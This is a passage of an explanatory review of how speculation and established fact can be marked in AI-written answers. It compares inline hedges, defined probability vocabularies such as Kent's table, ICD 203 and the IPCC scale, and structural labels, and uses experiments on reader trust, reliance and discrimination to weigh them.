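# Marking speculation and established fact in AI-written text: do structural markers work better than inline hedges?

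## What does it mean to mark speculation, and how can success be measured?

Marking speculation means showing in the text which claims rest on solid evidence and which go beyond it. Scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists have long used hedging words, probability scales and labelled sections to do this. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made unmarked speculation more common because they present established facts and guesses in the same fluent prose. Readers who cannot tell the two apart may doubt established facts or act on guesses.

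Human writers have also dropped warnings about uncertainty, with damaging results. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that helped make the case for war, but after the invasion investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reports that an official inquiry found no deliberate distortion of the intelligence, but concluded that warnings in the secret assessments were missing from the public document or not clear enough in it.

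### One answer, marked five ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why the local lake has turned green and gets this reply. (The lake and the reply are invented.)

> Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. This lake turned green ten days after the heaviest rain of the summer, so fertiliser washed off the surrounding land caused the bloom. Most of it came from the new golf course.

The statement about phosphorus is textbook ecology. The claim about fertiliser is an inference from the timing and the known mechanism, though a leaking sewer could have had the same effect. Nothing supports the claim about the golf course. All three are stated in the same tone, so a reader who knows no ecology has little basis for telling them apart. Here is the reply again with marks added.

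| Way of marking | The reply, rewritten |
|---|---|
| Inline hedges | Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. This lake turned green ten days after the heaviest rain of the summer, so fertiliser washed off the surrounding land probably caused the bloom. Most of it may have come from the new golf course. |
| Defined vocabulary | Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. Given the timing of the rain, fertiliser *likely* caused the bloom. It is *possible* that most of it came from the new golf course. Key: *likely* means a 65–85% chance, *possible* 20–50%. |
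| Separate sections | **Established:** Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. **Inferred from the timing of the rain:** Fertiliser washed off the surrounding land caused the bloom. **Speculation:** Most of it came from the new golf course. |
| Citations | Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. *Source: ecology textbook.* The lake turned green ten days after the heaviest rain of the summer, so fertiliser caused the bloom. *Source: county rainfall and water records.* Most of it came from the new golf course. *No source.* |
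| Scores or highlights | Phosphorus feeds algae in lakes. *99%* Fertiliser washed off the surrounding land caused the bloom. *75%* Most of it came from the new golf course. *30%* (Green, yellow and red backgrounds could replace the numbers.) |

An *inline hedge* is a word or phrase inside a sentence that weakens the claim, like "probably" and "may have" in the table. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models change the certainty of texts they rewrite, counts hedges, verbs such as "suggest" and attributions such as "according to" as signs of how committed a writer is to a claim. A *structural marker* gives the same kind of information through the form of the text: a section, a label, a citation, a defined vocabulary, a score or a highlight.

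A defined vocabulary falls between structural markers and inline hedges. Its words appear within sentences, as hedges do, but an agreed key fixes their meaning. Van der Bles and colleagues ranked nine ways of expressing uncertainty by how precisely each can convey its size, from a full probability distribution down to a denial that any uncertainty exists. They placed predefined categories one step above loose qualifying words.

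A mark is also only as good as the judgement behind it. Belem and colleagues distinguish the certainty a text expresses from whether its claims are true, and from whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A hedge may therefore be perfectly clear but attached to the wrong sentence. It may also be there without expressing real doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) separates "performed" hesitation from genuine hesitation, and found that performed markers were about twice as dense in text by language models as in human writing, whether expert or non-expert. Formal labels have the same limitation. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for labelling AI output, records the confidence a system declares separately from the confidence its evidence supports, and it warns that the resulting labels do not establish that a claim is correct or that a reader should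 rely on it.

### Fact, inference and speculation

The marks are meant to show a claim's *epistemic status*, meaning how well evidence supports it. An *established fact* is a claim that strong, checkable evidence supports and that informed people do not seriously dispute. An *inference* is a conclusion that goes beyond what the evidence states, and the reasoning behind it can be wrong. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) gives the example of a user who hands an AI system a company's quarterly report and asks whether the company is doing well. No sentence in the report answers that question, so the system has to choose what counts as doing well and then draw a conclusion. Two careful readers might choose differently. *Speculation* is a claim that goes beyond what the available evidence supports, whether or not it turns out to be true.

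Philosophers have argued over that last definition. Currie (2021), in *Science & Speculation*, finds that recent accounts agree that a speculation goes beyond the evidence and that people pursue it for what it may yield. Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, counts a hypothesis as speculation for anyone who does not know that there is evidence for it. Schindler, in a review of Achinstein's book *Speculation*, objects that this confuses speculation with ignorance, because someone who has never come across the evidence for man-made climate change is not thereby speculating about the climate.

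The objection also applies to a chatbot's reply. It makes more sense to judge whether a claim is speculative by the evidence available for it than by whether the writer looked it up. Otherwise, a well-tested claim would be marked as speculation whenever the writer hadn't checked it, and readers would learn to doubt established facts.

Currie goes further and drops evidence from the definition, because nearly every scientific result involves a step beyond the data, and an evidential definition would therefore make nearly all of science speculative to some degree. Currie proposes that a hypothesis is speculative insofar as it is justified by being productive, for instance by opening a new line of research. That definition may well suit working scientists, but the person at the green lake needs to know whether there is any reason to blame the golf course, and the evidential definition is the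 useful one for that purpose. Currie's point about degrees still applies. The boundary between inference and speculation is blurred, so some cases will be hard to classify under any scheme with three labels.

### Why speculation is not the same as low probability

Whether a claim is speculative depends on how well founded it is, which is separate from how likely it is. Van der Bles and colleagues imagine someone who flips a coin and covers it before looking. The chance of heads is one half, which is as uncertain as a yes-or-no question can get, but that figure is very well founded because people know a great deal about flipped coins. If the coin came from a trickster and might have two heads, the doubt shifts from the outcome to the assumptions behind the figure, and a single number does not easily express that doubt.

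*Direct* uncertainty is doubt about the claim itself, and *indirect* uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. The two vary independently. For example, "This lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning" can be an established fact about a very unlikely event, while "The golf course is definitely to blame" is a confident sentence with no evidence behind it. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have official rules that make a similar distinction between *likelihood* and *analytic confidence*.

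This makes the scores in the table look worse. A reader who sees 30% beside the golf-course claim cannot tell whether somebody tested water from twelve possible sources and found the golf course a weak candidate, or whether the claim is speculation and the system produced the number without evidence.

### What a mark can change in a reader

Studies of marking measure success in quite different ways. For example, a resident who reads the reply about the lake might be thinking of organising a protest against the golf course. A study could measure whether she notices the word "may" and, if so, whether she understands how much doubt the writer meant. It could also measure whether her belief in the claim falls and, separately, whether her trust in the chatbot does. Other studies might measure whether she checks the claim, perhaps by asking the county for its water tests, or whether she relies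 on it. *Reliance* is acting on or agreeing with an AI answer, and it becomes *overreliance* when the answer is wrong.

Improving one of these outcomes doesn't necessarily improve another. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, a second also saw a numerical range, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The average ratings were as follows.

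| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with verbal caveat | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Both the numerical range and the verbal caveat made readers see the number as less certain. Only the caveat significantly lowered trust in the number and in the writers, and the drop in trust in the writers did not recur when the team repeated the test. The range also told readers how large the uncertainty was, which the caveat did not, so the test compared more than words with numbers.

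In the follow-up experiment, too, readers noticed that the figure was uncertain without taking in how uncertain it was. The team halved and doubled the width of the range, and in the verbal version changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", but readers' sense of the uncertainty did not change significantly, perhaps because they had no context for judging whether a given range was wide.

Official categories can fail in a similar way. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link equally strong for both. Van der Bles and colleagues report considerable public confusion over this scale, which does not measure the size of the danger.

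### Telling claims apart, or doubting all of them

The most important outcome of marking speculation is *discrimination*, meaning how much more readers believe established claims than speculative ones. Discrimination is easy to confuse with *general distrust*, a fall in belief that affects both kinds of claim alike.

Marks are meant to lower readers' belief in speculative claims without lowering their belief in established ones. In a hypothetical study, readers rate their belief in a set of claims from 0 to 100. Without marks, they average 80 for the established claims and 75 for the speculative ones. With marks, the averages drop to 70 and 65. A researcher who looked only at the speculative claims would report a success, since belief in them fell by ten points. But belief in the established claims fell just as far, so the gap is still five points. Averages of 80 and 55 would show that the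 marks had worked, because belief would have fallen only for the speculative claims.

When readers sort claims instead of rating them, researchers can borrow a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Call it a *hit* when a reader recognises speculation as speculation, and a *false alarm* when a reader takes an established claim for speculation. The index of discrimination is

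d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A d' of zero means that readers cannot tell the two kinds of claim apart.

In a second invented case, readers without marks have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. With marks, the rates rise to 90% and 45%, which gives 1.282 − (−0.126), or about 1.41. Readers with marks catch more of the speculation, but they also suspect nearly half of the facts. Their ability to separate the two barely improves: shown one claim of each kind side by side, they would pick out the speculative one about 84% of the time, up from 83%.

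Readers did become more willing to call any claim speculation. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a formula for this *response bias*, c, as the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. Here c goes from −0.16 to −0.58, a clear shift towards answering "speculation". They also point out that cruder measures mix bias with discrimination. In this case the marks seem to have helped if we look only at the hit rate, but to have done harm if we subtract false alarms from hits, because that difference falls from 50 points to 45. However, d' is itself free of bias only if readers' impressions of both kinds of claim follow normal curves with equal spread.

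Average ratings can also mislead, so the 80 and 55 above should be treated with caution. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) models readers who rate true and fake news on a seven-point scale. The model holds the readers' ability to tell the two apart constant and changes only how they use the scale. The gap between the average ratings was about 1.0 when readers spread their answers over all seven points and about 2.2 when they mostly chose 1 or 7. A bright red label could plausibly push people towards the ends of a scale in the same way. Higham and colleagues recommend using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off on the scale. This area runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation, and it varied by only 0.019 across their scenarios.

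Misinformation researchers have already confused general scepticism with the ability to tell true from false. *Bad News* is a browser game that teaches people to recognise manipulation by having them spread misinformation, and early studies reported that players came to rate fake headlines as less reliable. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of the data. In all but two of the experiments it covered, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true from fake. One exception, a study of 1,002 people in India, had used one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues ran the test again with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them, players did not get better at telling true headlines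 from fake ones.

General scepticism has a drawback, because most of the news people see is true. Similarly, if most of the claims in an AI answer are sound, a mark that makes readers doubt everything a little will lead them to reject more good information than bad.

Readers already have some ability to judge claims. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of news judgements, found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 estimates. But whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether it is established, so an experiment on marking has to classify claims by the evidence behind them, not by how they turn out. For example, the resident who withheld judgement about the golf course will have read the reply correctly even if the county's tests one day trace the phosphorus there.

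## What do inline hedges do to readers?

In the hedged version of the lake reply, "probably" marks the inference about fertiliser and "may have" marks the speculation about the golf course. These words take up almost no room and need no key or special layout. A structural marker takes more effort to produce and to read, so it is worth using only if it helps readers in a way that inline hedges do not.

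### What a hedge conveys besides doubt

Readers who see "may" have to work out why the writer used it. The writer might be unsure, but might also be being polite. Someone who tells a colleague "you may have misread the chart" is often quite certain. Writers also hedge to avoid blame if the claim turns out to be wrong.

Readers of AI answers explain hedges in similar ways. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 186 people why an AI search engine had expressed uncertainty in some of its medical answers. Of these, 102 thought it couldn't answer the question, for instance because its sources conflicted. But a few thought the system was trying to seem human, keep its credibility or escape liability. A reader who takes a hedge for a legal disclaimer has little reason to doubt the hedged sentence more than any other.

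Hedges can also imply a recommendation, a property that the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called *directionality*. "There is some possibility that the treatment will help" and "it is quite uncertain whether the treatment will help" can describe the same modest chance, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. In experiments that Teigen and Brun published in 1999, people were much more willing to recommend a treatment described with the first kind of phrase, even though they translated both kinds into similar percentages.

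Directionality makes it hard to mark speculation neutrally. "Most of it may have come from the new golf course" weakens the claim but still points the reader towards the golf course. "It is doubtful that most of it came from the golf course" points the reader away from it and suggests that somebody has a reason for doubt. A writer who only means "there is no evidence for this" will struggle to find a hedge that does neither. However, Teigen and Brun studied choices and predictions, not whether readers can separate established claims from speculative ones.

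### Hedges placed at random

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues gave 404 US crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group got no AI help. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight answers were wrong. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone was free to look things up.

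When the AI's answers had no hedges, people agreed with them on 80.9% of questions and answered 63.9% correctly. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), which were not statistically significant. People with no AI help answered 74.2% correctly.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have stronger effects than impersonal ones, but their data give this only limited support. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell less, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and the difference was not significant.

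People also seem to have interpreted the two kinds of hedge differently. They were more likely to attribute the uncertainty to conflicting information or a hard question when the hedge was impersonal (51.5% against 41.3%), and to the limits of the system itself when it was in the first person (20.7% against 7.4%). The first interpretation is the useful one for marking speculation, since a chatbot can be unsure of a well-established fact.

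Agreement measures reliance, not discrimination. However, Kim and colleagues also split their results by whether the AI's answer was right, so we can calculate d', the index of discrimination described earlier. We count agreement with a right answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm.

| Answers shown | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
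| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The first-person hedge left d' almost unchanged. The impersonal hedge seems to have lowered it, because people rejected more of the right answers as well as more of the wrong ones. With only eight questions, small differences in d' mean little. Neither hedge would be expected to raise d', because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave readers no clue about whether the answer was right.

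Yet the first-person group was more accurate than the group that saw no hedges, whose d' was about 0.76. It did better even on questions where the answer had no hedge, getting 73.6% of those right and 75.7% of those with hedged answers. Seeing some hedges apparently made people more careful about every answer. They may have done better partly because they checked more. They searched the internet on 34.1% of questions with a hedged answer and 23.0% of the others, although the groups did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall.

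Being careful about every answer helps when half of them are wrong, but it helps less when the system is more accurate. In the first-person group, hedging a right answer lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, and hedging a wrong one raised it by 8.4. If those effects held elsewhere, a randomly placed first-person hedge would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold would be about 57%. These estimates leave out the extra care people took with unhedged answers.

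### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Hedges should help readers more when they are attached to the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* and directly measured how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their 301 US participants saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer.

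The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where chance is 0.5. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about their own likely errors did not reach the readers.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. They also varied the length, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation. Readers' estimates rose with each step in expressed confidence, and also with length. The longer explanations did not help readers spot errors, with discrimination averaging 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement. A long explanation may therefore offset part of a hedge's effect.

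Both scores are lower than those of the readers who saw ordinary explanations, probably because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence. A low-confidence answer could open with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of hedges that match the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues discarded the ratings where the wording did not match. For example, they kept a rating of a low-confidence answer only if the participant had seen the "not sure" version. In the remaining ratings, readers separated right from wrong answers better than readers of the ordinary explanations had, for all three models.

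This is good evidence that inline hedges can help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, though that is not quite the same as telling established claims from speculative ones. The evidence also comes from a simulation. No participant spent time with a chatbot whose hedges consistently matched its confidence, so the study cannot show whether people would learn to use such hedges or grow used to them and stop noticing.

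Hedges that match a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence, which is a limited guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a scenario in which a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### Exact wording and the reader's language

Reliance on an AI answer depends heavily on which hedge it contains. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings, including these:

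| Opening of the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages in the list are all multiples of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is only about four people, while the gap between the highest and lowest percentages is far too large to be chance. A writer who wants to mark a reasonable inference would look for a phrase in the middle of the range, where the effect of a given phrase is hard to predict. Readers also disagree about what probability a word such as "likely" stands for. The percentages measure only reliance, not whether people relied more on right answers than on wrong ones.

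A hedge can also lose force in another language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half of them in English, each with the opening words of an AI answer, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

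French and German hedges worked much as English ones did. In Japanese, people relied more on answers that contained any expression of doubt or certainty than they did in English. They relied on confidently worded answers 79% of the time, against an average of 66% in English, and were also more likely to rely on hedged answers. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary speech, so a Japanese "I think" may be a weaker sign of how sure the speaker is. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese. When the researchers prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of the expressions it used were hedges.

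If frequent hedging is the reason, readers of a chatbot that hedges almost every sentence in English could also learn to ignore its hedges. Rathi and colleagues did not test that. They also did not measure whether hedges helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, since participants saw only the opening of an answer and never learned the rest.

Leaving out the hedge also affects how much readers rely on a claim. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on answers that express neither doubt nor certainty even more than on confidently worded ones. The sentence about the golf course in the unmarked lake reply would therefore probably seem at least as reliable as if it had begun with "I am certain".

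### One hedging word or a whole sentence

Science journalists can hedge by putting "may" in the headline or by adding a sentence about the limits of the study. Psychologists at Cardiff University have tested both.

*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes experiments by Rachel Adams and colleagues on how readers interpret single words and phrases. The researchers first showed 71 people headlines such as "Being breast fed makes children behave better" and asked how strongly each implied that one thing caused the other. Plain causal headlines scored 75 or more out of 100. Versions with "is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored around 50, although style guides treat "linked to" as the stronger claim. In further experiments with hedging verbs, readers took "can make" as weaker than "makes" but stronger than the other wordings, and saw no difference between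 "may", "might" and "could".

The researchers concluded that readers recognise only three levels of causal claim: direct cause, "can cause", and everything weaker. They tested whether readers could tell wordings apart. Readers need that ability to tell established claims from speculative ones, but the study did not measure whether they could do so. A writer who uses "may" for a sound inference and "might" for a guess will convey no difference between them.

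Some hedging words do not make readers see a figure as more uncertain. In two of the later experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" or that net migration from the EU was "around 101,000" thought the figures no more uncertain than people who saw the bare numbers did. A full sentence saying that the exact figure was uncertain did have an effect, and raised the average uncertainty rating in the migration article from 4.47 to 5.52.

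Full-sentence caveats also had clear effects in science news. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people shortened press releases with different endings. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the researchers about 14 points less confident when the story ended by saying that more research was needed, and about 19 points less confident when it also explained why. Another group rated how cautious the researchers were. The average was 41 without a caveat, 57 when the story said more research was needed, and 62 when it also explained why. Neither caveat made the stories noticeably less interesting or harder to understand.

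In their second experiment, Bott and colleagues wrote caveats that gave no reason to doubt the finding. For example, a story about testosterone reducing empathy ended with "One caveat to the findings", followed by the statement that testosterone also increased activity in a certain part of the brain. These caveats still lowered the researchers' perceived confidence by about 6 points. The same information had no such effect when it followed a phrase like "In an exciting development".

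Bott and colleagues take this result as a reason to include caveats even when many readers won't follow them. The result is less encouraging for marking speculation, because it means that readers respond partly to the announcement of a caveat, even if the caveat has no substance. The sensible caveats in the first experiment had effects two to three times as large, so the content probably mattered too.

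In a third experiment, with full-length press releases, caveats again lowered perceived confidence. Switching from a dull topic to an appealing one changed interest by 10 points, while adding a caveat changed it by 0.2. In the fourth, 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases deserved a news article. Neither a caveat nor a softened headline significantly affected their choices. It was the only experiment of the four to include both caveats and single-word hedges, but it measured newsworthiness, so it doesn't show which conveys more caution.

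A caveat sentence can state what is in doubt and why. But it usually comes after the claim, often at the very end, and a later summary can easily drop it. If the lake reply ended with "Some of this is uncertain", the resident would know that part of it was in doubt but not which part. A "may" is less informative, but it is attached to the right claim. The experiments by Bott and colleagues cannot settle how much this matters, because they did not measure whether readers could tell doubtful claims from established ones. Participants rated how confident or cautious the researchers were about the story as a whole. A participant who doubted every sentence could have given the same rating as one who doubted only the main conclusion.

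### Does hedging cost trust?

Scientists and journalists often avoid mentioning uncertainty because they fear it will damage their credibility. The first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues gave that fear some support, but across all four of their online experiments, mentioning uncertainty lowered trust in the figures more than trust in their source. Explicit verbal statements of uncertainty lowered trust in the figures by 0.55 standard deviations and in their source by 0.21. Numerical ranges lowered trust in the figures by 0.15 and had almost no effect on trust in the source.

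Lower trust in an uncertain figure is not a problem in itself, because people should rely less on a number they know is uncertain. It would be a problem if the doubt spread beyond the figure, but this mostly did not happen in the migration experiment. The explicit statement lowered trust in the migration figure from 3.90 to 3.28, but did not significantly change trust in the civil servants responsible, in journalists or in government statistics as a whole. People who disliked immigration and people who favoured it reacted to the hedge in much the same way.

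A later, larger test found broadly the same pattern. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding that there was some uncertainty about the percentage lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale and trust in its source by 0.12. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a verbal statement of uncertainty about current or predicted deaths lowered trust in the number but not in the source, and a range lowered neither.

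Kerr and colleagues recommend giving a range where possible, but part of the advantage of ranges may be that people overlook them. In the UK study, people who read that the average number of deaths per day was about 555, with a range from 439 to 698, rated that number no more uncertain than people who saw only the 555 did (3.70 against 3.72). An analysis by van der Bles and colleagues suggests that hedges reduce trust by making people see more uncertainty. A range that people overlook will therefore do little to reduce their trust or to warn them of the uncertainty.

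The wording of a chatbot's hedges may affect how willing people are to use it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges lowered willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, whereas impersonal hedges did not lower it. Neither kind changed how trustworthy people said the system was. Because the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right, it was reasonable for people to be somewhat less willing to use the system. Willingness might not fall if the hedges appeared on the answers more likely to be wrong.

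The trust experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues did not measure how well readers tell well-founded figures from shaky ones, because they never asked people to compare the two. A field test on the BBC News website came closest. In a live article, 1,531 readers saw the unemployment rate as a bare number, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range, while every other figure appeared without a hedge. The range made the rate seem slightly more uncertain and did not reduce trust in it. But the survey did not ask about the other figures, so it could not show whether hedging the rate made readers doubt them too.

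## Does a fixed hedging vocabulary make hedges clearer?

Someone who reads "probably" in the lake reply has to guess how much doubt the writer meant. A vocabulary with an agreed definition for each hedge should remove the guesswork. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have drawn up such vocabularies, and psychologists have tested whether readers interpret the words as defined.

### "A serious possibility"

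In March 1951 US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that called a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

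Kent then put the same question to the rest of the board. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that their answers ranged from about a 20% to an 80% chance. This was more of a shock than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the board members had approved a sentence together without noticing that they disagreed about what it meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence was too rough for such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five levels of probability.

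| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent kept "possible" out of the table and reserved it for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". This is close to a marker for speculation, since it signals that there is no basis for a number. But Kent conceded that many people use "possible" to mean "not very likely", and such readers will think the odds are low when the writer meant that they were unknown.

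Some of Kent's colleagues wanted to print the table inside the back cover of every estimate, while others laughed at it or ignored it. The most serious opponents, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that writing about human affairs could convey only a general sense of likelihood, and that plenty of readers read as loosely as the poets wrote. Kent gave up on an official key. The list of accepted synonyms had also kept growing, so that "likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" all counted as "probable", and a complete key would have been too long to be much use. Wark's survey from the same period, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found that people broadly agreed on what "probable" and some of its equivalents meant but disagreed a great deal about other expressions.

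### Seven steps of likelihood and three of confidence

US intelligence agencies later adopted a vocabulary with numbers attached to the terms. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. The directive requires analysts who express a likelihood to use one of these two sets of terms.

| Chance | First set | Second set |
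|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive also tells analysts to keep information apart from judgement, and to treat their confidence in a judgement as separate from its likelihood. Confidence depends on the evidence and logic behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst writing about the lake could say: "Fertiliser likely caused the bloom. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the timing fits but nobody has ruled out a leaking sewer." Writing "We have moderate confidence that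 fertiliser likely caused the bloom" would break the rule.

The rule exists because senior officials complained that they could not follow sentences of the second kind. The National Intelligence University, which trains US analysts, traced the history in a research note that ODNI released in 2024. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons, like others of its time, gave confidence levels without explaining them. After Congress told the agencies to express uncertainty properly, a 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they did not agree on the criteria for each level. All of them gave most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them.

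Moving the two statements into separate sentences did not end the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018, and the note describes an apparent habit of rating most judgements "moderate".

Better definitions might not be enough, because much of what makes an event seem likely also makes an analyst confident. In the note's invented examples, an analyst could plausibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would be nonsense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade. Likelihood and confidence are less independent than the lottery ticket example suggested, because good evidence can support any probability, including a tiny one, but poor evidence cannot support near-certainty.

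Readers confuse confidence with probability, even where the two should be distinct. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, report two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. A statement of high confidence should narrow a reader's range of plausible probabilities without moving it up or down, but confidence terms moved people's estimates more than they changed the width of their ranges. Both the analysts and the other participants made this mistake. A reader who learns that confidence in the fertiliser explanation is only moderate may therefore conclude that fertiliser is a less likely cause.

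### A key that few readers open

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a vocabulary much like the American one. It uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%, "likely" for above 66%, "unlikely" for below 33% and "very unlikely" for below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested these words in 2009 with sentences from the IPCC's reports. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes the design. One group got no key, a second could consult the IPCC's table whenever they liked, and a third saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The third group's interpretations came closest to the IPCC's definitions.

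Budescu's group repeated the test in 24 countries. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers' interpretations matched the official definitions 27% of the time when the table was behind a link and 40% when the numbers were in brackets. Participants clicked the link only one time in eight. In another study by Budescu's group, readers who could look at the table did no better than readers with no key (19% against 21%), while those with bracketed numbers reached 30%.

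Even 40% is low for people who had the answer in front of them. This may be partly because the IPCC's categories overlap. "Likely" officially covers everything from 66% to 100%, but a reader could reasonably suppose that it stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

The ranges in ICD 203 do not overlap in this way, and Wintle and colleagues tested them on 924 people, about half of them in Australia. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports, for example that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate, and gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind. One group saw the official range in brackets after the phrase, a second could see it by moving the mouse over the phrase, a third could open the full table through a link, and a fourth had no access to the ranges.

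To score the answers, the researchers compared each reader's range with the official one:

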